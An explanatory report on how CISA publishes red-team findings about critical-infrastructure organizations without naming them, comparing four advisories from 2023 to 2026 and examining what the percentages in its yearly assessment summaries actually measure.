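# Publishing government red-team findings about companies without naming them

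## What does it mean to publish a red-team result without naming the target?

An American water and wastewater utility asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to try to break into its network. CISA is the federal agency that helps the owners of essential services defend their computer systems. Its team got in by persuading three employees to click a malicious link. After defenders cut the team off, it continued from a machine the utility lent it, and it later gave the utility a detailed private report. On August 25, 2026, CISA published the lessons, calling the utility only "Organization B".

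CISA tested a government body at the same time and called it Organization A. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* that both had volunteered. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that CISA also worked with both on the public text. In effect, an organization lets strangers learn from its failures in exchange for keeping its name from its customers, competitors and enemies.

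### What the testers do

A red-team assessment is an authorized simulated attack that tests whether an organization can prevent, detect and stop an intruder. The assessment described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) took about three months and had two phases. In the first, the team tried to get into the network, stay there unnoticed and reach "sensitive business systems", CISA's term for the machines that matter most to the organization. In the second, it deliberately acted conspicuously to see whether anyone would react. It created administrator accounts, sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network and ran imitation ransomware.

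Other security checks test less than a red team does. A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses, and CISA offers one for internet-facing systems, according to its *Cyber Services Fact Sheet*. A scan can reveal that a server runs outdated software, but it doesn't show how far an attacker could get by exploiting it. An audit compares an organization's rules, records and settings with a standard. In the 2024 case, the red team got in through a web server with a known flaw. The organization had put a protective filter in front of that server, but had left the filter in a mode that monitored traffic without blocking any. An auditor with a checklist might well have marked the filter as in place.

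Investigators of a real breach work from the traces the intruder left, some of which the intruder may have erased. In a red-team assessment, the attackers write the account themselves, so its description of the attack is unusually reliable. Its description of the defence is less reliable. In its second phase, the 2024 team could not fully see how the organization responded, and CISA listed the organization's "reported reactions" instead. The team also did not have time to follow up everything it had found, which is normal. Although a break-in proves that a way in exists, a failed attempt does not prove that there is none, because the team may have missed it in the weeks it had.

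A few people inside the assessed organization, called trusted agents, know about the test and coordinate it with the red team. The rest of the security staff respond, or fail to respond, as they would to a real intruder. In the 2024 case, the trusted agents gave the team a list of priority targets and the address ranges that held sensitive systems. When defenders noticed an intruder on an important management server, the trusted agents clarified that it was the red team. Eventually they and the team agreed that the defenders should stop blocking and only watch. The assessed organization therefore helps shape the test long before anybody drafts a public account of it.

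### Why CISA needs an invitation

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, cites two provisions in title 6 of the U.S. Code for its tests of private organizations. Under section 652, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*, its director must give technical help "upon request" to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as water, power and finance whose failure would seriously harm the country. Section 659, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, provides for help to federal and non-federal entities in general, also upon request. Neither provision mentions simulated attacks, but CISA treats a red-team assessment as a form of technical assistance.

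Companies can choose whether to ask for help, but section 659 gives the director "sole and unreviewable discretion" over whom to help, so a company that asks cannot insist on receiving it. The help is free for companies that do receive it.

Federal civilian agencies have no such choice, because a separate law, 44 U.S.C. 3553, allows CISA to hunt for weaknesses in their systems with or without notice or permission. In 2023 CISA spent about eight months testing one large agency, beginning with an unannounced attack.

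CISA's statutory functions include giving security recommendations and sharing information about cybersecurity risks with bodies outside the federal government. Congress also required safeguards against unauthorized disclosure, and under section 652 the department may use the material it receives only for official duties. None of these provisions requires CISA to keep an organization that volunteers for a test anonymous. They leave anonymity to CISA's practice and whatever it agreed with the organization, although other laws may add protection. The rule is stricter when CISA uses a subpoena to find out who owns a vulnerable device. In that case the U.S. Code bars it, with some exceptions, from passing on nonpublic information that identifies the owner.

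### From private findings to public text

The raw findings include stolen passwords and keys, copies of staff directories, screenshots and the team's log of its steps. In the 2024 case, the team kept its assessment data on servers it had set up for the attack. The organization had its own logs and whatever the team chose to show the trusted agents during the test. Some findings must be reported before the test ends. When the team realized how easily anyone could enter through that web server, CISA sent the organization an official notification mid-test. This prompted the defenders to hunt for intruders, and over several weeks they cut off much of the team's access.

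After the test, CISA writes a private report and gives it to the organization. This report has to include the specifics, because an engineer cannot repair a machine without knowing which one it is. The published documents don't show who may edit the report. The protection duties in sections 652 and 659 apply to the government and don't stop an organization from showing its own report to an insurer, a regulator or a journalist, though a contract might.

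Control over the text matters most when the advisory is being drafted for publication, but this stage is also the least clear. CISA's standard phrase is that it drafted the advisory "in coordination with the assessed organization", which could mean anything from a courtesy reading to a veto. CISA does not specify in its introductions whether the organization can remove a sentence, or who decides if the two disagree. It used the same phrase about the federal agency it had attacked without notice, which suggests that coordination is an editorial routine rather than a right that volunteers bargain for. Volunteers still have leverage, because the programme depends on organizations requesting assessments and would suffer if many participants felt exposed in print.

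A PDF of the 2024 advisory on CISA's website still carries the label TLP:AMBER+STRICT, a Traffic Light Protocol marking that bars recipients from sharing a document outside their own organization. According to a note beside the label, CISA will publish the text as TLP:CLEAR, which means it is open to everyone. A restricted version therefore seems to have existed before the public one, although the file doesn't indicate who received it. Its opening pages match the public text almost word for word, so any details that someone wanted removed had probably been removed by then.

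The published text mainly replaces identifying names with placeholders. An account becomes WEBUSER1, a server becomes UDHOST, and a network becomes "a second subnet". Product names, software versions and the order of events remain. After release, no one can in practice withdraw a detail, because other organizations circulate the text within days. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing organization, published its summary, *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), two days after the advisory.

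### A missing name and an unknown identity

All the advisories mentioned so far are case reports, which are published accounts that describe one assessment or compare a few, with the names withheld. CISA issued its first in February 2023, at least two more in 2024, and then the August 2026 one. Starks calls them "few and far between". An aggregate report gives counts or percentages over many assessments and describes no single organization. CISA has such statistics in mind when it decides whom to help. According to its fact sheet, it manages its waiting list partly so that the data it collects represent the country's variety.

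Aggregate reports and case reports hide an organization in different ways. An aggregate report combines the organization's results with those of others, which works only if the group is large enough. If an average covers two companies, each can use its own result to calculate the other's. A case report describes a single organization, so its protection depends on the editors leaving out details that could identify it.

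This is why a withheld name and an unknown identity are separate things. The anonymity set is the group of all organizations that fit everything a publication says about its unnamed subject. Take two invented descriptions:

- "A water utility in Ohio": the anonymity set is every water utility in Ohio.
- "A water utility in Ohio that shut down its billing system for two days last March": the anonymity set may be a single utility.

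Both lines would keep a promise to print no name, but anyone who remembers the billing outage can identify the company in the second. Identification means working out, with certainty or high probability, which organization an anonymized publication describes. How hard that is depends on the reader as well as the text, because a former contractor can rule out candidates that a stranger cannot.

CISA has varied how much detail it gives about the target. Its notice of the first advisory (CISA, 2023) describes a large critical infrastructure organization "with a mature cyber posture" and several geographically separate sites. The summary of the November 2024 advisory describes the target only as a critical infrastructure organization, without giving its sector. In 2026 readers learned the sector of both organizations, and WaterISAC told its members that the better performer was from their own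 sector. Each added detail helps readers judge whether the lesson applies to their own organization, but it also leaves fewer organizations that could be the target.

### Who reads these reports, and for what

Security staff at other organizations want to know how the attackers got in, which alarms went off, which did not, and what would have stopped the attack. They can use all of this without knowing whose network it was. When the first advisory came out, the American Hospital Association recommended it to its members, and its adviser John Riggi called it "an excellent guide" to tools that catch an attack early (AHA, 2023).

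Customers want to know whether their own supplier failed the test. Legislators and regulators want to know whether the organization fixed the problem, whether the rest of its sector is in the same state, and whether anyone should be held accountable. Most of these questions can't be answered without a name, or at least a way to compare one organization with another. CISA also did not set out to answer them. It addressed its release notice for the November 2024 advisory to critical infrastructure organizations, network defenders and software manufacturers, not to citizens or legislators.

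Attackers also read the published findings, and they would most like to find an unrepaired weakness together with the name of its owner. Descriptions of method are less useful to them, since the 2024 team relied heavily on tools that anyone can download or buy and on an attack recipe that was already public. They may gain more from the passages about which behaviour the defenders failed to notice. Delaying publication gives the organization time for repairs, and withholding its name makes the findings harder to exploit. But a legislator would need that name to hold anyone responsible, so leaving it out also protects the organization from accountability.

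That conflict is sharper for frontier AI developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their most valuable secret is their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights and has enough computers can run the model without paying the enormous cost of training it, and can remove the developer's safeguards. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and it cannot switch off the copy. If the model is good at breaking into computers, for example, much of the harm would fall on people who never dealt with the company and cannot inspect its defences, which makes those defences a public question. US agencies already treat the copying of such models as a security matter. In September 2026 they drew attention to Chinese firms' distillation campaigns,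 according to Executive Gov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*. Distillation produces an imitation by training a new model on an existing one's outputs, whereas stolen weights are the model itself. A frontier AI developer could ask CISA for a red-team assessment today, since section 659 covers non-federal entities of every kind. But a case report about "a frontier AI developer" would have an anonymity set of only a handful of companies, even before CISA described any of the developer's systems.

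## What do CISA's reports on single intrusions reveal?

Four CISA advisories issued between February 2023 and August 2026 describe its red team's intrusions into the networks of five organizations. In all five, the team took over the Windows domain, the central directory that controls who can log in to which machine. Whoever controls the domain can pose as almost any employee. Because the team succeeded every time, readers learn much more from what slowed it down and whether anyone noticed than from the fact that it got in.

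### Strong walls and few guards

The first advisory, numbered AA23-059A, appeared on February 28, 2023. CISA (2023) had spent three months in 2022 testing a large critical infrastructure organization with sites across the United States. The team searched more than three million of the organization's internet addresses for an easy way in and found none. It then turned to phishing, sending messages that trick people into opening a malicious file or link. Two of the first seven targets fell for the emails, and a second round gave the team lasting access. From there it took control of the domain and spread from site to site.

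The trusted agents had set two specialized servers as targets, and the team reached workstations connected to both but didn't get into either server. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, stopped the team at the first server. The team ran out of time at the second before it could try a plan that CISA considered viable. A real intruder would have had no deadline, so a defence protected only the first server.

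This organization tested itself regularly and fixed the problems it found. The team obtained the scrambled passwords of 610 service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people, and could not crack any of them. But a password that the login system depended on had stayed the same for over a decade, so an intruder who stole it could have forged logins for years.

In its summary CISA states that the organization never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. The detailed results are a little kinder. Of 13 deliberately conspicuous actions, ten drew no reaction at all. In the other three cases:

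- antivirus software removed a malicious file;
- four users reported the imitation ransomware;
- defenders interrupted a mass query of the directory, isolated the machine it came from and sent it for forensic examination.

That isolated machine might have led a persistent investigator to the rest of the intrusion. Still, the organization had worked hard to keep intruders out but had little that would catch one already inside. CISA's first recommendation was to record what normal activity looks like, so that unusual activity stands out.

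Because CISA withheld the organization's sector, readers of the advisory can't tell whether the organization depended on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The CyberWire quoted Jori VanAntwerp, the head of the security company SynSaber, who noticed that CISA had not mentioned this technology. He was not sure that the intrusion would have disrupted the organization's operations.

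### What CISA can do without an invitation

The second advisory, AA24-193A, came out on July 11, 2024, and covers the federal agency that CISA attacked without notice. It is useful here mainly as a contrast to the voluntary tests. CISA spent about five months of 2023 imitating a foreign state's hackers, then three months working with the agency's staff to improve detection. The team entered one part of the network through an unpatched web server and another by phishing. Nobody detected the team during the attack phase, even when a fault in one of its tools sent out eight gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon.

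The team had told the agency's trusted agents about the unpatched server soon after getting in. The agency took over two weeks to install the patch and never examined the affected servers thoroughly. CISA blamed weak controls and poor logs, as well as bureaucracy and scattered teams that hindered the defenders. It criticized the agency for looking mainly for signs of known attacks, which a careful intruder avoids leaving.

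The team then used the agency's connections to partner agencies to break into their networks as well. CISA says ordinary assessments rarely test such paths, partly because of legal agreements and divided ownership. A private company can invite CISA into its own network but can't give it permission to test its suppliers' networks. A real intruder wouldn't need permission, so the reports on voluntary tests may understate how far one could get into other companies' networks.

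### The vulnerability that management already knew about

AA24-326A, published in November 2024, again covers an organization that volunteered. CISA's red team sent phishing emails to 13 people. The attempt failed, as CISA says, but one recipient did run two malicious files. A protective program that the team had not known about stopped the files and raised an alert. The organization's security staff did not read the alert, so they missed an early warning that somebody was trying to get in.

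The team looked for another entrance and found a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets anyone who finds it run commands there. The team had not installed it, and the defenders had not known it existed. In its summary, CISA attributes the web shell to a third party's earlier security assessment. CISA is less certain later in the report, where it writes that the trusted agents thought the web shell was probably left over from the organization's vulnerability disclosure programme, which invited outsiders to look for flaws and report them.

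Within a week the team had secure footholds on four Linux servers, and about two weeks after entry it controlled the Windows domain. It had found 61 private login keys and a password in plain text in shared storage. CISA adds that taking over a domain's directory is not unusual in its tests and that few defenders can monitor it well. This remark is informative because it draws on many assessments, although CISA gives no figures.

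The defenders did better than this speed suggests. After CISA notified them about the entry point, they took the website off the public internet, though they left the server running, and a week later they declared an incident. Over the following weeks they cut the team's access to four machines. They noticed a powerful login key being used at odd times and for odd lengths of time, the kind of sign that the organization in the 2023 case had missed. Almost all of this happened on the Linux side, and they missed most of what the team did on the Windows side, so a single verdict of "detected" or "undetected" would be wrong about half of the network.

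In the second phase the team again carried out 13 conspicuous actions, and some of the results are instructive:

- An alert for new administrator accounts existed, but it was switched off. Once the trusted agents and the team discovered this, the organization turned it on, the team repeated the action, and the alert worked.
- The organization's systems probably blocked the first attempt to send out a gigabyte of mock data. The second attempt succeeded, and the defenders cut off the machine hours later.
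- Nine employees saw the imitation ransomware and two reported it. Five probably restarted their computers, while another kept closing the program and went on working.

#### Did the team reach the machinery?

The trusted agents also asked the team to try to get into an internal network that contained operational technology. The team never found a way in, but it did get into a database that collects readings from the equipment and feeds them to monitoring dashboards. CISA says the team could have tampered with such data, which the organization uses to make decisions.

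The team also targeted the office computers of people who run the organization's critical systems. On one computer, it found a user connected to a screen labelled "System Status and Alarm Monitoring" and the credentials to open it. The screen was a human-machine interface, a dashboard operators use to monitor the equipment. The team opened the interface but stopped there because little time remained. It found no way to compromise the devices behind the interface.

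In the alert that accompanied the advisory, CISA (2024) describes this as an attack path "to compromise a domain controller and human machine interface". The alert and the advisory are consistent if "compromise" means opening a screen that the team had no right to see. But a reader of the alert alone might think that the team could have operated the plant, and nothing in the advisory supports that. CISA also doesn't establish that the access was harmless. It doesn't say whether a person at that screen could send commands or only watch, and operators who trust a falsified reading can do damage themselves.

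#### Who had accepted the risk?

The finding about management is the most unusual in the four advisories. Before CISA arrived, the organization's security team had warned managers that software on the web server was outdated and unsafe, and the managers had accepted the risk. The security team then set up the disclosure programme, and a participant broke in through the same flaw. The break-in persuaded management to support the protective filter that turned out to block nothing.

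CISA concludes that the leadership "deprioritized" the flaw and misjudged how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do. No scan could have revealed the decision to keep the old software. CISA also faults the security team, which either had no process for checking that the filter worked or did not follow the one it had.

CISA also uses the case to argue that software manufacturers should take responsibility for secure products, because owners of critical infrastructure bear too much of the burden of insecure ones. Parts of the case fit that argument, such as an old Windows version which by default let ordinary users see who the administrators were. Other parts fit it badly. The shared storage where the login keys were found was safe by default, but the organization had turned the protection off to keep a few old systems working. It also ran outdated software even after its own staff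 objected.

### Two organizations, one red team

With only one case, readers can't easily tell whether an intrusion succeeded because the attacker was brilliant or because the defender was poor. CISA reduced this difficulty in AA26-237A, "A Tale of Two SOCs", which covers two organizations. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches a network for intruders and responds to them. CISA tested both organizations at the same time with what it called "similar tradecraft", according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

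Organization A, the government body, had left default passwords on a web application. The red team used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address and gained access to four workstations. It then took over the domain, three sensitive business systems and parts of the organization's cloud services. The team read the security staff's email to find out whether anyone had noticed. Paganini reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) that the team also recorded keystrokes and screens on the security staff's computers. The staff were not preparing a response.

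Staff at Organization A did not recognize the intrusion, although their tools raised low- and medium-severity alerts about the red team. Those alerts came in among thousands of false alarms, many of them ranked higher. The organization ran several operations centres with different products, and none could see what the others saw. In one case, analysts looked at a genuine alert, could not find out who owned the server, and closed the alert as a false positive. They had no clear procedure for escalating doubtful cases and little authority to act on their own.

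At Organization B, the water utility, each of the three clicks on a malicious link triggered a medium-severity alert. The staff investigated and isolated the three computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Working from a machine that the utility then lent it, the red team found a readable password for an account with excessive rights and used it to take over the domain. It also gained access to every employee's mailbox. When the team reached a gateway machine at the edge of the utility's operational technology, the staff detected it again and isolated the machine, and the team never entered the control systems.

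Both organizations in this advisory received alerts of modest severity, but only the utility had people who could recognize what an alert meant and were allowed to disconnect a computer. Reading either case alone would obscure this fairly narrow difference. Organization A's result could suggest that CISA's team is too good to catch, and the utility's would look like another total defeat because it lost its domain and had its email exposed.

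Some commentators, though, drew stronger conclusions than an uncontrolled comparison of two organizations can support. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig claims in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* that the gap "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". Yet Organization A had several monitoring products with no shared view, which is partly a problem of tools. WaterISAC told its members that the utility's advantage did not come from a bigger budget, which may be true, but readers can't compare the budgets of two organizations whose names they don't know. The attacks also differed. Employees at Organization A received emails from a colleague's network, which people tend to trust more than messages from outside.

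The utility's later results also need separate treatment, because they show what an intruder could do from a machine inside the network, not that CISA's team would have found another way to gain that access. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) makes the more defensible point that quick containment did not fix the weaknesses in accounts and cloud permissions. According to Paganini, the utility detected some of the team's activity in the cloud, but only after the team had got in.

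Both organizations lacked the same safeguard, a Microsoft feature that restricts how programs, rather than people, may log in to cloud services. CISA says its team has never seen an organization use this feature in any assessment (Expert Insights, *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity*, 2026). This may be the most useful sentence in the advisory for defenders at other organizations, because it suggests that nearly all the organizations CISA tests have the same gap. It also doesn't make Organization A or Organization B any easier to identify.

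Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, sums up the obstacles as isolated teams, too much technology and blind spots in the cloud. CISA had already criticized scattered teams and bureaucracy at the federal agency two years earlier, and both the November 2024 and 2026 cases involved unread or dismissed alerts. Because the reports cover only five organizations, which CISA selected for publication, they can't establish how common these failures are. They do show how the failures happen, for example when an analyst closes an alert because nobody knows whose server it is.

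### What CISA prints and what it leaves out

CISA has no standard way of describing an assessed organization. It revealed the sector in one advisory and the number of sites in another, and it often reveals more about an organization's technology than about its business. For the 2026 pair, none of Starks, Paganini and eWeek reports an organization's size, its number of sites or the dates of the tests.

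| | AA23-059A (February 2023) | AA24-193A (July 2024) | AA24-326A (November 2024) | AA26-237A (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sector** | Critical infrastructure, sector withheld | Federal civilian government | Critical infrastructure, sector withheld | A: government services and facilities; B: water and wastewater |
| **Size and sites** | "Large"; sites across the US, at least six of them numbered | "Large"; connected to several partner agencies | No overall size; hundreds of Linux users, operators at two distant sites | None reported |
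| **Time of the test** | Three months in 2022 | About eight months in 2023 | About three months, year not given | Both at the same time; no dates reported |
| **Products named** | Windows Server 2012 R2, SharePoint, KeePass | Solaris, Windows, and an Oracle product with the exact flaw | Windows Server 2012 R2, Ansible Tower, Office 365 | Microsoft Entra ID, Amazon Web Services |
| **Telling details** | Over three million internet addresses; 610 service accounts; music software on servers | Two passwords unchanged for over eight years; eight gigabytes of unnoticed traffic | 61 login keys; the label on an operator's screen; nine employees' reactions to ransomware | Isolation times of 2, 10 and 20 minutes; a server nobody could trace to an owner |
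| **Withheld besides the name** | Purpose of the two target servers; maker of the device-management software | Names of the partner agencies | The outdated product through which the team entered | Names of the people and systems involved |

CISA names some products and not others, and does not say why. It named the federal agency's unpatched Oracle software and gave the flaw's catalogue number. Four months later, in AA24-326A, it did not name the outdated product, though it named several others in the same network. This is possibly because defenders need to know which Microsoft setting to change, whereas naming an old and perhaps uncommon product would mostly help someone trying to identify the organization using it.

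In 2026 CISA named the sectors of both organizations it compared, which it hadn't done for either of the earlier volunteers. Because readers knew that Organization B was in the water sector, WaterISAC could point out to its members what small teams might copy. Nobody could have done the same with AA24-326A, although its passages on alarms and operators would have interested any sector that runs physical equipment. A wish to flatter the water sector can't fully explain CISA's choice, because it also named the sector of the organization that did badly. A comparison is also harder to learn from when the reader doesn't know what kinds of organization it covers.

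### What would CISA have cut if it had named the organization?

CISA has not published versions of these advisories that name the organizations. What such versions would have left out can only be inferred from who would have had reason to object. The most likely omission is AA24-326A's account of management's decisions. If the organization were named, customers, insurers and courts would learn that its executives had knowingly kept unsafe software, and journalists could soon work out which executives. An organization with any influence over the draft would probably have fought that passage first, even though managers elsewhere could learn a good deal from it.

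CISA would probably also have left out details about individual people if it had named their employers. In the 2023 case, the team saw an employee respond to a compulsory password change by changing only the last character. In 2024 CISA described nine people's responses to the fake ransomware, and in 2026 it described analysts whose email its team had read. While the employer is unknown, only colleagues can guess who these people are, and naming it would let outsiders guess too.

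Weaknesses that take years to repair form another group. CISA could hardly publish the route from an office computer to a named utility's alarm screen unless it was sure that the utility had closed it. In the federal case, naming the agency would also have exposed its partner agencies, since outsiders could look up whom it works with. CISA could have published its general advice and praise with names attached, and the water utility might even have liked being named alongside those isolation times.

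The federal advisory complicates this reasoning a little. CISA did not need the agency's permission to attack it, yet it withheld the agency's name and published harsh findings about slow repairs and bureaucracy. So no two advisories differ only in whether they name the organisation, and nobody can measure how much more candid anonymity makes them.

Anonymity may also let imprecise wording go uncorrected. In the 2023 case, the organization had isolated a machine and sent it for examination, yet CISA wrote in its summary that the organization detected nothing. In 2024 CISA announced the "compromise" of an operator interface that its team had opened and then left alone. If the organizations had been named, they would have had strong reasons to dispute these statements before publication and to correct them publicly afterwards. As it is, they can't complain publicly without identifying themselves.

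## What do CISA's yearly summaries measure?

CISA's case reports describe five intrusions in detail, while its yearly summaries aggregate 457 tests from the Risk and Vulnerability Assessment (RVA) programme for fiscal years 2019 to 2023. Most of the published percentages do not measure the share of organizations against which an attack worked, although many appear to. The difference is large enough to turn an apparent fall into a rise.

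### A broader and less secretive test

According to CISA (2021), an RVA can include attempts to break into the network, tests of web applications and wireless connections, attempts to trick employees, and reviews of how servers and databases are set up.

An RVA is closer to a penetration test than to a red-team assessment. FedTech (2025), a trade magazine for government technology staff, describes penetration tests as announced in advance, limited in scope and designed to find as many weaknesses as possible, with the defenders' cooperation. A red team works in secret towards a few chosen targets. The boundary isn't sharp, since CISA says an RVA may include an evaluation of detection and response. But CISA's infographics for 2021 and 2023, which break down the results of each year's tests, contain no figures for how often defenders noticed the testers. They therefore don't cover the difference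 that mattered most between the two organizations in the 2026 case report.

### Sorting attacks into a catalogue

CISA's teams sort their results using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real intruders have used. In the catalogue, a tactic is an intruder's aim, such as getting into the network, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as sending a malicious link. The 2023 tests covered 11 of the 14 tactics. Shared categories let CISA add up results from a federal agency and a port without describing either.

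The most important technique in these summaries is "valid accounts", which means logging in with genuine credentials. The testers may have stolen or guessed a password, found an unchanged default password, or used the account of someone who had left. In CISA's *FY21 RVA Results*, the infographic for fiscal 2021, "valid accounts" is the top technique under four tactics: getting in, staying in, gaining higher privileges and avoiding detection. A single stolen administrator password could plausibly count under all four, so the four results aren't independent.

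The labels also affect the rankings. The 2021 infographic lists "OS Credential Dumping" at 13.1% and "Credential Dumping" at 7.5%, which appear to be newer and older names for the same technique, copying passwords from a computer's memory or files. Combined, they would total 20.6%, more than the 19.9% for the top-ranked way of stealing credentials, which tricks office computers into sending login data to the attacker.

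### The published results

CISA mapped 44 of its assessments for fiscal 2019, and the wording of its notice suggests it may have conducted more. It reported 37 assessments for 2020, 112 for 2021 and 121 for 2022. For 2023, CISA (2024) gives 143 in its written analysis, but the accompanying infographic, *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results*, gives 145. CISA does not explain the difference in either document. The totals for 2022 and 2023 also include work with the Coast Guard, which tests ports and other maritime infrastructure, so they cover a different population from the earlier totals.

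In 2020, phishing links were the most common way in, at 49%, followed by valid accounts and attacks on internet-facing applications at 11.8% each. In 2021, valid accounts rose to 51.5%, ahead of phishing links at 36.0%. Valid accounts stayed above 50% in 2022 and fell to 41.3% in 2023, when phishing links were at 26.3%.

Valid accounts were also the most common way for testers to gain higher privileges once inside. Their share was 37.5% in 2020, 47.4% in 2021 and 44.7% in 2023. Testers most often moved between machines using "pass the hash", which means logging in with the scrambled form of a password without learning the password. It accounted for 29.8% of successes in 2020 and 27.3% in 2021.

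### What is the percentage a percentage of?

CISA calls these figures success rates. In the 2021 infographic, for example, it writes that valid accounts "were used to gain initial access in 51.5%" of that year's RVAs. If that description were right, readers could convert any percentage to a number of organizations. With 44 assessments, as in fiscal 2019, 45.5% would be 20 organizations and 2.3% would be one, so no technique that worked at least once could have a rate below 2.3%.

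The 2021 figures fail this check. CISA gives 0.7% for the rarest way in, but one organization out of 112 is 0.9%. No whole number of organizations out of 112 comes to 51.5% either, because 57 is 50.9% and 58 is 51.8%. The percentages for all the ways in also add up to exactly 100, which would be a coincidence if testers could get into the same organization in more than one way.

The percentages in CISA's yearly summaries make sense as shares of all the successful entries that the teams recorded. In the written analysis for 2021, CISA (2022) describes the valid accounts figure as 51% of "successful attempts to gain initial access". But in the same document, CISA also writes that phishing links "were successful 36 percent of the time", which sounds as if about one phishing attempt in three worked. Readers can't calculate that rate from the summary, because CISA doesn't report how many attempts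 failed.

The two measures can rank techniques in opposite orders. In an invented example, testers try one technique 10 times and succeed 9 times, then try another 100 times and succeed 30 times. The first works 90% of the time but accounts for only 23% of the 39 successes, while the second works 30% of the time and accounts for 77%. CISA's measure is the share of successes, so it would make the second technique look more than three times as successful as the first.

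The shares also depend on how many techniques the testers use for each aim. In 2021 they used more than 20 ways of exploring networks, and each accounted for part of the total. The most common, listing user accounts, made up 8.9%, but the testers could have listed accounts at a larger share of organizations.

Journalists have understandably misread the figures. Dark Reading (2021) reported that phishing links had gained entry in 49% of the 2020 assessments. The Record's *CISA: Most cyberattacks on gov'ts, critical infrastructure involve valid credentials* went further and presented the 2022 figure as a share of all cyberattacks on such organizations. That confuses the methods of CISA's testers with those of criminals and spies, who have other aims and don't need to avoid disruption.

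#### Working back to the counts

The percentages are precise enough to work out the probable counts behind them. For 2021, the smallest total that fits every published percentage for ways of gaining access is 136 recorded entries, 70 of which involved valid accounts. The same arithmetic gives 327 entries for 2023 and 51 for 2020. CISA did not publish these counts, and larger multiples of them would also fit.

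| | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessments** | 37 | 112 | 143 or 145 |
| **Smallest number of recorded entries that fits** | 51 | 136 | 327 |
| **Valid accounts: published share** | 11.8% | 51.5% | 41.3% |
| **Valid accounts: implied entries** | 6 | 70 | 135 |
| **Valid accounts: entries per 100 assessments** | 16 | 63 | 93 or 94 |
| **Phishing links: published share** | 49% | 36.0% | 26.3% |
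| **Phishing links: implied entries** | 25 | 49 | 86 |
| **Phishing links: entries per 100 assessments** | 68 | 44 | 59 or 60 |

Between 2021 and 2023 the published shares of both techniques fell by about ten percentage points because the testers recorded many more entries of other kinds. The implied number of entries per assessment rose for both techniques, so the falling shares don't show that organizations had become better at protecting passwords or spotting malicious emails.

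The rise isn't good evidence that security got worse, either. The teams recorded about 1.2 entries per assessment in 2021 and 2.3 in 2023. They may have found more ways in or kept fuller records. The counts also don't show how many organizations were affected. If no team recorded the same technique twice in one assessment, they used valid accounts to get into 70 of the 112 networks in 2021, or 62.5%. If some teams did, the share was lower and could be below the 51.5% in CISA's caption.

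### The attack path that nobody took

Each written analysis since fiscal 2020 centers on a "sample attack path", a sequence of steps from breaking in to taking data out. The path is a composite, though a reader could mistake it for a case report. For the 2020 summary, CISA based it "loosely" on methods that had worked in various assessments and noted that it "does not directly align" with what the teams did. The path had six steps that year and 11 in the 2021 and 2023 summaries.

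CISA illustrates the steps with the methods of real hackers, citing an Iranian group in the 2020 summary, a Russian one in 2021 and several Chinese groups in 2023. These passages show that foreign governments use similar techniques, not that any of those groups attacked an assessed organization.

The steps in the summaries' attack paths are not always typical of the tests. The 2021 infographic includes a "potential attack path" titled "Phish and Intel Chips", in which the attacker steals credentials by brute force, guessing passwords in bulk. Brute force accounted for 2.9% of successful credential thefts in that year's tests.

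Even a path made only of the most common techniques might match very few organizations. If the leading technique at each of six steps were used half the time, and the choice at one step didn't affect the next, all six would occur together in one assessment out of 64, or about two of the 112 in fiscal 2021. Defenders can learn from a composite how one weakness leads to another, which they can't learn from a list of percentages, but they can't learn from it how often the whole sequence happens.

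### Why a changed percentage need not mean changed security

Correct counts would solve only part of the problem, because CISA chooses which private companies to assess from those that volunteer for an RVA. In its 2023 analysis, CISA describes the recipients outside the federal government as "high priority" infrastructure operators and "select" state, local, tribal and territorial bodies.

The direction of this selection bias is unclear. A company that asks for a test may take security more seriously than its competitors, or it may suspect trouble or be unable to afford a private tester. CISA's efforts to keep its waiting list representative can't remove the bias, because only organizations that asked are on the list.

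CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*, the page that introduces the summaries, warns that the data aren't "a rigorous statistical representation" of the country's organizations, citing the limited sample size. A larger sample would reduce the influence of chance, but organizations that request an assessment could still differ from those that don't.

The mix of sectors also changes. CISA acknowledges in a footnote to the 2023 analysis that the number of assessments varies between sectors, but it doesn't publish the numbers. Suppose a technique works against 30% of power companies and 60% of local governments. If CISA tests 80 power companies and 20 local governments, the technique succeeds against 36 of the 100. If CISA tests 20 power companies and 80 local governments the next year, the technique succeeds against 54, which raises the success rate by half even though no organization's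 security has changed.

Repeat tests could distort the results in the opposite direction. An organization that fixes its faults and then asks for another test will tend to lower the testers' success rate. If many do so, the country may seem to be improving when only the organizations that CISA tests repeatedly are improving. The summaries don't show which organizations CISA had tested before.

The figures also depend on the testers' choices. CISA says in the 2023 analysis that its teams look for the easiest way in. A team that gets in by phishing on the first day has less reason to spend the week attacking a web server. Attacks on internet-facing applications made up only 2.2% of recorded entries in 2021, but this doesn't mean that such applications were safe. CISA's red team got into two of the five networks in its case reports through web servers.

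In its analyses for 2020, 2021 and 2023, CISA reports that most successful attacks used common methods, such as phishing and default credentials, and that many organizations had the same weaknesses. This is the most dependable result in the summaries, though also the least numerical. The repetition is some evidence that these weaknesses persist among the kinds of organizations CISA tests, but it can't show whether they are becoming rarer.

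### What would show a trend?

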